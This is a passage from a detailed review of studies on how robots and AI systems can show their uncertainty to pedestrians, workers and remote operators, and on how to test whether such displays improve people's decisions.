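Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested stated confidence on pedestrians, whose decision is closer to that of the worker at the junction. Twenty-six people aged 18 to 34 wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a simulated two-lane street at night. An automated car approached from the right and began braking 35 metres away. Each person experienced four versions:

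| Version | What the car did |
|---|---|
| Percentage, high confidence | Braked smoothly and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with 90% |
| Percentage, low confidence | Braked smoothly and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with 20% |
| Movement, high confidence | Slowed from 11 to 4 metres per second, sped up to 6, then stopped |
| Movement, low confidence | Slowed from 11 to 2 metres per second, sped up to 7, then stopped |

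In every version, the car projected a green zebra crossing onto the road when it stopped.

People trusted the car more when it displayed a percentage than when it braked unevenly (p = 0.001), and they felt safer (p < 0.001). They also trusted it more when its confidence was high than when it was low (p = 0.003), and again felt safer (p < 0.001). Nineteen of the 26 people preferred the percentage. They found uneven braking especially hard to interpret when confidence was low, but found a display of 20 per cent about as intuitive as one of 90 per cent.

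Luo and colleagues' conclusion that explicit communication led to higher trust "regardless of the actual confidence level conveyed" holds only in comparison with uneven braking. Trust still fell when the stated confidence was low. In interviews, 12 people said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less.

The trial can't show that a percentage is better than no information about uncertainty, because it lacked a fifth version in which the car braked smoothly and displayed no percentage. The higher ratings may have come from the smooth braking rather than the number. Even the high-confidence movement included a burst of acceleration towards the pedestrian, which a person could reasonably dislike regardless of its intended meaning.

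Luo and colleagues also could not measure whether people's trust was deserved. The car always stopped and the percentages did not come from a model, so a car that displayed 20 per cent was as safe as one that displayed 90. They measured the effects with questionnaires and interviews, so the results don't establish whether people waited longer at 20 per cent, although one participant said they would.

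### Misread percentages and unnoticed screens

Four of Luo and colleagues' participants thought the percentage was the car's battery level, and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. Others thought it was confidence, or accuracy in detecting the pedestrian. Even someone who knows that 20 per cent is a confidence level can't tell whether it means the car has barely detected the pedestrian or is unlikely to stop. A clearer label would name the event, as in "chance of stopping: 90 per cent".

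The direction of the scale can also confuse people. After each batch of pills, Schömbs and colleagues asked people to estimate the robot's average "uncertainty", although the screen had shown its confidence. For the batch with 100 per cent confidence, screen users gave an average of 76 per cent, and their answers varied very widely. Some may have taken the question literally and entered zero.

People also have to notice the screen. Luo and colleagues' participants found the sign at the front of the car harder to read from the side. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a robot resembling a delivery robot in three public places over nine days and made it get stuck at ambiguous obstacles. When it was stuck, a pair of lenses flipped open, and screens behind them highlighted the object the robot supposedly could not interpret and displayed a request for help.

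During the first days, most passers-by paid little attention. The researchers added a waving flag, which did not increase involvement much, and then tried a beep. They had hidden the screens to arouse curiosity, so an open display would probably attract more attention. Their picture still had an advantage over a percentage because it showed people where the problem was.

### What to take from the two trials

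When the stated confidence was high, people packing pills shipped more of them and pedestrians trusted the car more. Some people in each trial wanted near certainty. One pedestrian felt unsafe even at 95 per cent, and some people packing pills at first intended to test everything below 100 per cent. Both trials used invented confidence values, so neither could show whether following them leads to better decisions.

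The pill packers' trust did not change significantly with the display or the confidence level, but the pedestrians' trust changed with both. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher stakes of crossing a road. As further evidence, they cite two online delivery-robot studies by Cumbal and colleagues, in which showing confidence made the robot seem more predictable but did not significantly affect most other ratings.

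The stakes are probably only part of the explanation, since Schömbs and colleagues chose pills because defective ones could harm people. The difference between movement and the screen more likely comes from how the movement affected the person watching. The robot arm only took longer over a box, while the car accelerated towards someone waiting to cross.

A robot arm at a bench can reasonably mark a doubtful item with a short pause if the worker only needs to know whether to check it. For example, the arm could pause above a gear that its camera can't identify clearly. The pause wouldn't show where the elbow may go, so the worker would still need a drawing of the arm's path. If the worker has to apply a threshold, as the pill packers did, a screen is better because it can show the difference between 90 and 99 per cent.

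The car trial suggests that a mobile robot should not vary its speed to signal uncertainty. The robot at the junction should slow down when its software can't predict what will happen, but it should do so smoothly and avoid speeding up again while somebody is deciding whether to cross. A percentage on its front would be a poor substitute for a band, because the worker would have to read it, work out what it refers to and guess where else the robot might go. One of Luo and colleagues' participants said that all they needed to know was whether they could cross.

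### Figures, colours and vibration

A screen can show confidence as a number or a colour. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared the two in an online office task with 104 people and no robot. Participants answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

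| Scores of the wrong and right reply | Traffic lights shown | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The researchers suggest that for one email, the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply, while for the other, the two yellow lights encouraged them to compare the replies. The groups also differed significantly on another email, which the researchers couldn't explain, so some of these differences may come from the emails themselves. Reported workload did not differ significantly.

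The result suggests that a colour's usefulness depends heavily on where the designer puts the boundaries. If a robot's light turns from green to yellow at 80 per cent, people can tell 79 per cent from 81 but not from 50. The boundary should be at the confidence level where a person's better choice changes. For the worker at the junction, the choice changed at a one-in-ten chance that the robot would have to stop, so the light would need to change at 90 per cent confidence rather than 80.

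The stated confidence has to be accurate, whatever form it takes. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports experiments in which overstated confidence led people to rely on AI advice when they shouldn't have, and understated confidence led them to reject advice they should have used. Both errors reduced how much the AI improved people's accuracy. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, high stated confidence slightly raised trust but made performance slightly worse, probably because people relied on the AI too much. Low confidence reduced trust and agreement with the AI, and diagnosis took longer.

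Vibration could reach a worker whose eyes are busy. In *Human-robot collaboration in virtual reality* (Legendi, Syberfeldt and colleagues, 2026), 30 people worked with a virtual robot without vibration, with constant vibration, and with vibration that followed the robot's speed. One of the two groups received guidance on the procedure and more information about the vibration and the robot's safety function. An overall test found a difference between the groups, but follow-up tests did not support it. This pilot study therefore gives designers little reason to add vibration yet. Vibration that follows the robot's current speed also does not show how its path may change.

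## Helping an operator decide when to take over

The operator supervising the eight hospital delivery robots can let a robot carry on, send it another way, or stop it. A stuck robot left alone may block a corridor for ten minutes, but stepping in too early delays a robot that would have freed itself and leaves nobody watching the other seven.

The operator can watch each robot's uncertainty on a display and judge when to step in, or the robot's software can track the uncertainty and request help when it passes a threshold.

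### Watching the display or waiting for a request

An operator watching a robot can use knowledge that the software lacks, such as that visiting hours have begun or a lift is out of order. The operator may also notice a robot heading for the wrong ward even when the band around its path is narrow, indicating low uncertainty. But watching takes a lot of attention. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that people must monitor the robot continuously and correctly predict what it will do next.

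An operator supervising eight robots cannot watch all their uncertainty bands continuously. If the operator looks at each robot for four seconds in turn, they return to each one every 32 seconds. When a robot's band widens for ten seconds and then narrows again, the operator has only about a 44 per cent chance of seeing it, because the widening must overlap with that robot's four-second turn. Interruptions or fatigue late in a shift would lower that chance.

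Requests leave the operator free for other work, but they work well only if the uncertainty threshold that triggers them is set well. If it is too low, requests arrive constantly and the operator may start to dismiss them, while a threshold that is too high makes them arrive late or not at all. No threshold helps when a prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low, as happened with the uncalibrated model on the slippery floor in Marques and Berenson's simulation.

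### Takeovers in driving simulators

Most evidence on whether showing uncertainty helps people take over comes from simulated self-driving cars that need a person as a backup. The main trials date from 2013 to 2019.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed some drivers a schematic uncertain face when the car's situation was unclear. All drivers used both a more reliable and a less reliable system while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had this symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the system's fallibility. They trusted the car more, plausibly because a car that signals uncertainty gives people a reason to rely on it the rest of the time.

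In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a display of seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers with the bars trusted the car less and looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster.

Kunze and colleagues then ran their own trial with 34 people. The simulated car drove along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while people searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to 91 metres at its thickest. One group, but not the other, saw a display of a beating heart with a number that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. The automation failed once, in thick fog near the end. Both groups received an alert seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle.

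| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time from alert to first reaction | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |

The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, so the extra margin probably came from what people had seen before the alert. Eye tracking supports this. When the fog closed in, the share of time people with the display spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points, while the other group's share hardly changed. People with the display also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly.

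Everyone could see the fog, but only people with the display trusted the car less as visibility fell. The others seem not to have connected the fog with the car's sensors. A hospital robot's uncertainty often has no visible cause, so operators might find it harder to believe. The trial also had no false warnings, because the only failure came while the display was at its maximum.

However, people with the display reported more effort and found fewer targets on the tablet, even in clear weather, because they kept checking the number. Before the alert, they spent 12 per cent of their time looking at the display. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Kunze argues that people busy with something else are likely to miss changes on displays they must look at directly. A display that people can notice from the corner of their eye might avoid this. Colour is a reasonable candidate, since Kunze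 and colleagues had found in their sorting study that people agreed closely on the order of hues.

### Why lower trust can be a success

All three displays improved takeovers, but they affected trust differently. Trust rose in Beller and colleagues' trial, fell in Helldin and colleagues' trial, and went up and down with visibility in Kunze and colleagues' trial.

Average trust is a poor measure of whether a display helps, as an invented example from the hospital illustrates. Suppose a robot completes 98 of 100 trips without help when the corridors are quiet, but only 70 of 100 during visiting hours. Without a display, the operator's trust is 90 out of 100 all day. With one, it is 95 when the corridors are quiet and 65 during visiting hours. If half the trips fall in each period, average trust drops from 90 to 80, but the operator now watches the robot when it is more likely to need help and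 leaves it alone the rest of the time. A display that lowered trust by ten points all day would produce the same average but only make the operator check more often.

More recent driving research is less encouraging about using an uncertainty display on its own. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested three aids for guiding people's gaze back to the road when they were doing something else on a head-up display while the car drove. According to Seeing Machines' 2026 summary, showing uncertainty without interrupting the other activity may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. Interruptions made people switch between their activity and the road. Combining the two looked most promising, because people also stopped their activity more often on their own. It is still unclear whether this makes takeovers safer.

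The 2025 and 2026 trials most relevant to operators come from robotics. They measured either how well a robot detects that it needs help or how well people step in, but not whether an uncertainty display improves people's decisions.

### Turning a wide interval into a warning

Software can use the width of an interval as a warning signal. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Teleoperation*, did this for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The joystick moves in two dimensions but the arm has seven joints, so a learned model has to infer the seven joint speeds that the person wants. It also predicts a range for each speed, and conformal prediction widens the ranges after misses and narrows them after hits. The software then combines the widths into one number:

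$$U = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_7^2}$$

Each w is the width of the range for one joint. When U exceeds a threshold, the software flags the moment as uncertain, and the arm could then stop or ask the person what they want.

In a cup-grasping task, the calibrated ranges contained the intended movement 92.6 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. The uncalibrated ranges contained it 52.7 per cent of the time. In a second version of the task, the model's average error was nearly twice as large at moments flagged with a warning as at other times.

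They did not pick out the moments that mattered most, though. In that second version, the recorded movements all ended precisely at the cup's handle but took different routes through the open space before it. The software flagged the open space, where many routes would work, and its uncertainty was lowest at the handle. An operator would therefore get warnings when little was at stake. Zhao and colleagues also had to choose a different threshold for each task, and they tested only the algorithm, not how a person would use the warnings.

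A delivery robot could similarly request a takeover whenever the uncertainty band two seconds ahead extends more than, say, 40 centimetres to either side of the predicted path. This would interrupt the operator needlessly in an empty hall and might come too late in a narrow doorway, so the threshold should depend on how much room the robot has.

### Asking when more than one action is possible

The width of a band can't show that a robot is unsure which of several distinct options to choose. For example, a robot told to bring "that soda" may find both a Coke and a Sprite on the counter. The software can score each option and keep those whose scores pass a limit set by conformal prediction. The robot then acts if only one option remains, or asks the operator to choose if there are more.

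KnowNo, a system that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, works this way. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to reduce its needless questions by giving the language model similar past cases, with explanations of which options were valid. They compared the methods on 200 written household tasks, with a target success rate of 85 per cent:

| | KnowNo | Introspective planning |
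|---|---|---|
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% |
| Asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% |
| Wrong when sure | 35.3% | 21.6% |

The bottom row counts only the tasks in which the robot didn't ask, so it can make the improvement in safety look larger than it is. KnowNo didn't ask in 45 of the 200 tasks and introspective planning didn't in 74, so each method was confidently wrong at most about 16 times. Introspective planning removed many needless questions but didn't clearly reduce the mistakes made without asking, which an operator can't anticipate. Both methods used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that is now well out of date, so newer models would probably ask fewer needless questions and make fewer of these mistakes.

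*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) goes further by having the robot ask for help only when the person's possible intentions call for different actions. For example, a robot sorting groceries may not know whether a person wants "vegetables" or "produce" in a bin, but it needn't ask if the item goes in the same bin either way. The user can set limits on how often the robot asks and how often it fails.

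They tested it on a simulated robot car that had to avoid meeting another car in one of five narrow hallways. Their robot asked for help in 27 per cent of cases and succeeded in 86 per cent. KnowNo asked in 58 per cent and succeeded in 87 per cent, while a robot that never asked succeeded in 59 per cent. In the hospital, a robot using the same rule would not ask the operator for help when a nurse might turn left or walk straight on but the robot should wait in either case.

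Neither comparison measured human performance, and a real operator may answer late or wrongly. In the hallways, a simulated person always gave the right answer. In the household tasks, a question counted as a success if the right option was on the list.

### Handing over before the robot fails

Thompson and colleagues tested requests for help with a physical robot. A surgical research robot had to pull pieces of chicken and cattle tissue into a given shape, using five models trained for the same job. How much the models disagreed barely distinguished attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. The change in disagreement after the first step distinguished them much better, because disagreement tended to fall more when the robot was going to succeed. The researchers used 30 attempts to set one threshold for the arm's position and another for its rotation. When the change passed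 a threshold, the robot requested help and a person finished the job by remote control.

Working alone, the robot succeeded in 19 of 40 test attempts. The table shows how well each rule picked out the other 21:

| Request based on | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 20 | 1 | 9 |

With the position rule, the robot and person together succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts (38 of 40), compared with 47.5 per cent for the robot alone. This measures the detector rather than the person's judgement, because the person didn't have to decide when to step in. Nobody tested whether a surgeon watching the robot would have caught the same failures.

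Thompson and colleagues also give a way to choose between such rules. A needless request can cause a failure elsewhere by distracting the person from another patient or robot. If p is the chance of this, the best rule is the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{missed failures} + p \times \text{needless requests}$$

If p is the probability that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere, the expected number of failures is 2 + 4p for the position rule and 1 + 9p for the "either" rule. The "either" rule is therefore better when p is below one in five. A surgeon with one patient would probably prefer it, but someone supervising several robots might not.

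When failures are rare, a larger share of help requests are false alarms. More than half of these test attempts were going to fail, because the researchers included difficult cases. Suppose a hospital robot fails on 50 of 1,000 trips and its detector is as accurate as the position rule. It would request help on about 45 of those 50 trips, but also on about 200 of the 950 that would have gone well. About four in five requests would be unnecessary, and an operator who learned this might start ignoring them all.

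Thresholds may not suit a new task either. When Thompson and colleagues applied theirs to a task with two arms, the position rule produced seven requests in ten attempts, only one of which was necessary. The rotation rule produced only that one.

### When novices and experienced operators step in

The value of a request also depends on who answers it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics and five were experienced. They saw the robot's planned path on a map, its camera pictures and status messages, but no display of uncertainty.

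In each tunnel, people could step in once by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Until then, they watched a recording of the robot, so everyone saw the same difficulties. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot would explore after that correction. The studies of robots' requests lack such a measure of human performance.

Novices stepped in early, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. Intermediate and experienced operators waited until the robot had met an obstacle and had time to free itself. One said that the robot sometimes solves a problem on its own after 10 to 20 seconds. Experienced operators also directed the robot away from the trouble spot, while in one tunnel the less experienced operators sent it into a narrow passage where it got stuck.

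The robot explored more after corrections by intermediate and experienced operators than it did alone. After corrections by novices, it did not explore significantly more (p = 0.13). Yet novices rated their confidence in their corrections at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and higher than intermediate operators (4.2), though only 19 people answered that question.

In one tunnel the robot did better alone than with anybody's help. It made no serious mistake until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed. Most had presumably used their one correction by then or did not realize that a robot could be in difficulty while it was still moving.

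The differences between groups are less certain than they appear from the reported statistics. The study had only five experienced operators, and the analysis treated each person's four decisions as if they came from four people. Participants were also allowed only one correction, which may have changed when they used it.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. This preference appeared stronger among novices, but the difference by expertise was not significant. If the robot asked, operators would know when to step in, but they would still have to decide what to do next. A novice might choose badly, for example by sending the robot into a narrow passage.

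### One display for both

Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots should estimate an operator's expertise from their behaviour, then guide novices more and interrupt experts less. The robot could misjudge expertise, because an expert who sees trouble coming and a nervous novice both step in early. A safer starting point is to show everyone the same display, with requests that novices can follow and details that experienced operators can use to overrule those requests.

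In the hospital control room, the display could show no warning while a robot's uncertainty is low or makes no difference to what the robot should do. When a robot gets stuck, the display could show how long it has been trying and how often it has freed itself from similar places, for example "stuck for 8 seconds; usually clear within 20". A novice can then see the reason to wait, which experienced operators already know. If the robot is still stuck after 20 seconds, it requests help and offers two or three routes, with the space it needs drawn on the map. An experienced operator can ignore the suggestions and draw another route, and the stop button works throughout.

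A confidence percentage would be a poor substitute for those routes. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored a robot's stated confidence.

The display should also guard against robots that are wrong but report high confidence, since they won't request help. Every few minutes, it could interrupt the operator, as in the driving research, to show a robot that has not requested help, along with its destination and the reason for its route. This would give the operator a chance to notice a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong ward. The frequency of these checks should be tested, because each one takes attention away from a robot that may need it.

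## Testing whether people decide better or only feel surer

People's ratings of a display cannot alone show whether it helps them decide better or only makes them feel surer. Engineers also have to give people decisions with right and wrong answers, and compare how well they decide with the uncertainty band and with simpler displays. There seems to be no such trial of a calibrated band with a real robot. The best controlled evidence comes from people labelling pictures and text on a computer. They were more accurate on average when an AI listed several possible labels for uncertain cases and fewer for clear ones, but the benefit varied a good deal from case to case.

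Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured accuracy and confidence in the same 27 people. The participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 and then 3.81. Confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy, so measuring confidence alone would have made the explanation look more useful than the AI's answer.

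### A test at the junction

The test needs a decision with a right answer. At the warehouse junction, the worker stands at a line with the hand cart and has two seconds to say "cross" or "wait" as the robot approaches. "Wait" is right if the robot then enters the space the worker would need. For safety, the worker can watch a full-size recording in virtual reality, or a real robot from behind the line. The robot has to complete its run whatever the worker says, so the engineers always learn which answer was right.

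Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that someone can choose well on the available information and still be unlucky. A worker who crosses when the risk is one in a hundred has chosen sensibly, even if the robot swerves. Luck matters less over many crossings, so each worker should make at least several dozen decisions with each display.

The order of the displays should differ from person to person. Each comparison then answers a different question:

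| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Planned path and no display | Does seeing the plan help? |
| Path with band and path alone | Is the band worth adding? |
| Varying band and fixed-width band with the same coverage | Do people use the changes in width? |
| Right and wrong predictions | How much does the display harm people when it is wrong? |
| More and less reliable robot | Do trust and reliance follow reliability? |
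| First session and a later one | Does the effect grow or fade with practice? |

Without the fixed-width band, researchers can't tell whether a benefit comes from the changes in width or from a broader strip that makes everyone more careful. If people do equally well with the fixed and varying bands, they are not using the changes in width.

A test of whether people decide better has to include some wrong predictions. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Pilots with either aid handled the ice better when its information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if they had the command display. The study would have missed this harm if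 it had tested only accurate information.

The robot should go outside a 90 per cent band on about ten of every 100 crossings, and the main part of the test should keep to that rate. If engineers add many more misses, the 90 per cent label becomes false and people are right to ignore the band. Failures that the software does not predict, such as a narrow band when the sensors have missed a pedestrian, belong in a separate block of crossings, as does a period in which the robot is less reliable.

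For every crossing, the engineers record the worker's choice and how long it took. Faster choices are an improvement only if the worker doesn't make more mistakes. A choice made after the two seconds counts as late even if it is correct.

Reliance is harder to record, because a worker who crosses when the display shows a clear lane may have intended to cross anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a method in which people decide once before they see the advice and once after. Someone who abandons a right answer because of wrong advice has over-relied, and someone who corrects a wrong answer because of right advice has relied appropriately. If the first answer matches the advice, the method can't measure reliance. Two seconds is too short for two answers, so using this method requires a version of the test that pauses the recording.

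Workers should also rate separately how sure they are of their own choice and how much they believe the display. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants checking a language model's answers gave both ratings for each question. The two ratings can differ widely, since a worker who distrusts the display may be very sure that waiting is right. Engineers could ask for these ratings after every fifth crossing to avoid slowing every decision.

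### Testing again after practice

A useful display can seem nearly useless at first. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people an AI's answers to a visual task, each with a stated confidence. People judged whether each answer was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. The task itself gave no clue, so they could rely only on the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
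|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently too confident or not confident enough. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44 per cent of the people who saw it still got no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials right. Practice may therefore fail to correct a worker who reads the band backwards, taking a wide strip to mean plenty of room, for instance.

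These participants learned quickly partly because they were told after every answer whether they were right. The confidence was also unusually informative: someone using it perfectly would have been right 97 per cent of the time. A worker at a real junction gets less feedback and may not look back to see what the robot did. A second test should follow a week or two of ordinary use, because results from practice with feedback could overstate what people learn on the job.

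### Computing whether people can tell danger from safety

The share of correct answers can conceal a dangerous change in behaviour, as an invented example shows. In 100 test crossings, the robot enters the worker's space in 50. People judge these crossings without a band, with band A and with band B:

| | No band | Band A | Band B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crossings called dangerous | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
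| Safe crossings called dangerous | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Missed dangers | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Correct answers | 70 | 90 | 68 |

Sensitivity, or d′, which Rosen and colleagues used in their headset trial, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of dangerous crossings that people call dangerous, and F is the share of safe crossings that they call dangerous. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The three results are:

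$$\begin{aligned}
\text{No band:}\quad & z(0.70) - z(0.30) = 0.52 + 0.52 \approx 1.05\\
\text{Band A:}\quad & z(0.90) - z(0.10) = 1.28 + 1.28 \approx 2.56\\
\text{Band B:}\quad & z(0.50) - z(0.14) = 0 + 1.08 = 1.08
\end{aligned}$$

Band A more than doubles people's sensitivity, while band B barely changes it. Band B does make people readier to call a crossing safe, which they do 68 times instead of 50. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but miss 25 dangers instead of 15. Their average self-reported confidence rises from 60 to 80 per cent, although their accuracy falls from 70 to 68 per cent, so they go from 10 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident.

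The tendency to favour one answer is called response bias. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which applies these measures to pictures of hazardous and safe scenes, computes it as

$$\beta = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]\,d'}$$

A value of 1 means that people favour neither answer, and a higher value means that they lean towards "safe". The value is 1 without a band and 1.79 with band B. If somebody detects every danger, z is infinite, so the same study replaces a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of dangerous crossings. With 50 dangerous crossings, the share becomes 0.99.

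*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses caused by relying on an AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell when it is the better judge. The distinction matters for what the warehouse does next. Managers could tell workers to be more careful with band B, but even if this worked perfectly, the workers would decide no better than they did without a band.

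Counting correct answers also treats every mistake as equally serious, which Hullman and colleagues criticise. In the earlier example, waiting took 6 seconds and a forced stop took 60. The engineers made half the test crossings dangerous so that they could measure both kinds of mistake efficiently, but perhaps only 20 in 100 real crossings are dangerous. If people make mistakes at the same rates as in the test, delays over 100 real crossings would total 588 seconds without a band, 276 with band A and 727 with band B. A worker who always waited would lose 600 seconds. Band B is therefore worse than always waiting, even though people using it answered 68 per cent of the test correctly.

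Which kind of error is worse varies by setting. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), an early report on showing a robot arm's movements in a headset, treats false alarms as harmful because they slow the collaboration considerably.

A hundred crossings are enough to show that band A helps, but too few to show that band B makes no difference. Even if every answer were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for band B's effect on d′ would run from about −0.7 to +0.8. With 1,600 crossings per display, it would narrow to about 0.2 either side of the estimate, which would begin to support the claim that band B leaves d′ unchanged.

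### Trials with sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible labels for a photograph, much as it produced a list of options for the robot sent to fetch a soda. The set may contain only "bucket" if the photograph is clear, but "bucket", "bottle" and "candle" if it is blurred.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such sets in a preregistered trial, meaning they published their plan before collecting data. They gave each of 450 people one of three tasks. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the AI's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The conformal sets and the three-label lists had the same target coverage, and the researchers told people what it was.

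| Task | Average size of conformal set | Benefit over three labels (d) | Benefit over no help (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object in a photograph | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Name the emotion in a comment | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Classify a name in a sentence | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Here d is Cohen's d (not d′), the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people. All six differences were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1 per cent of the time with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with three labels, so the medium-sized effect was a difference of 3.7 percentage points.

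The conformal sets contained the right label slightly less often than the three-label lists did, so higher coverage cannot explain the benefit. But the sets were shorter on average, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of a shorter list from the effect of seeing the AI's uncertainty change. In a follow-up with another 50 people, the researchers made the sets for the emotion task a little longer, and accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent.

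People answered significantly faster with conformal sets in only one of the three tasks. In two tasks, people with the sets were also less accurate than the AI's first choice, which was right 67.2 per cent of the time in the emotion task.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a less uniform benefit. They asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the AI's most likely label with its score, its ten most likely labels with their scores, or a conformal set without scores. Overall accuracy was 41 per cent without predictions, 63 per cent with one label, 64 per cent with ten labels and 66 per cent with conformal sets.

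The similar totals hide large differences between images. The researchers had altered some images with heavy blur, snow or frost, so that they no longer resembled the images used for calibration:

| Images | Average set size | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
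| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy altered images, people shown sets of possible labels did worst, although every set contained the right label. On hard ordinary images, their accuracy dropped from 74.2 to 52.8 per cent when the sets grew from about 8 labels to about 52. On hard altered images, sets looked clearly better than the other displays, but the larger sets gave people no advantage over working alone. People with no predictions scored 52.2 per cent on the images with larger sets and 23.6 per cent on the images with smaller ones.

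The comparison on hard altered images also favoured the sets, which contained the right label for 18 of the 20 images, while the lists of ten contained it for only eight. A robot's band can lose much more coverage than the sets did when conditions change, as happened in the slippery-floor simulation, and these results give no reason to expect a benefit in such conditions.

### Later trials and criticism

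Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran preregistered trials on three tasks and found that prediction sets helped people more with some groups of cases than with others. Calibrating each group separately to give them all the same coverage made the inequality worse. The sets became longer for the difficult groups and shorter for the easy ones, and people's accuracy depended more on the length of the sets than on their coverage.

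A warehouse that calibrates quiet and busy junctions separately may see the same effect, with wide bands helping least where decisions are hardest. Equalising the size of the sets, as the researchers propose, would be a bad idea for a robot because it would make the bands too narrow at busy junctions and mislead people where the danger is greatest. Engineers should keep the separate calibration and check whether the band improves decisions at each kind of junction.

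People also do not always make good use of a set that contains the right answer. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose something else. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people missed right answers inside the set more often than they found right answers outside it. Nobody can restrict a pedestrian's choices like this. A control room could restrict its operators to the routes a robot offers, but they could then not correct the robot if it left out the right one.

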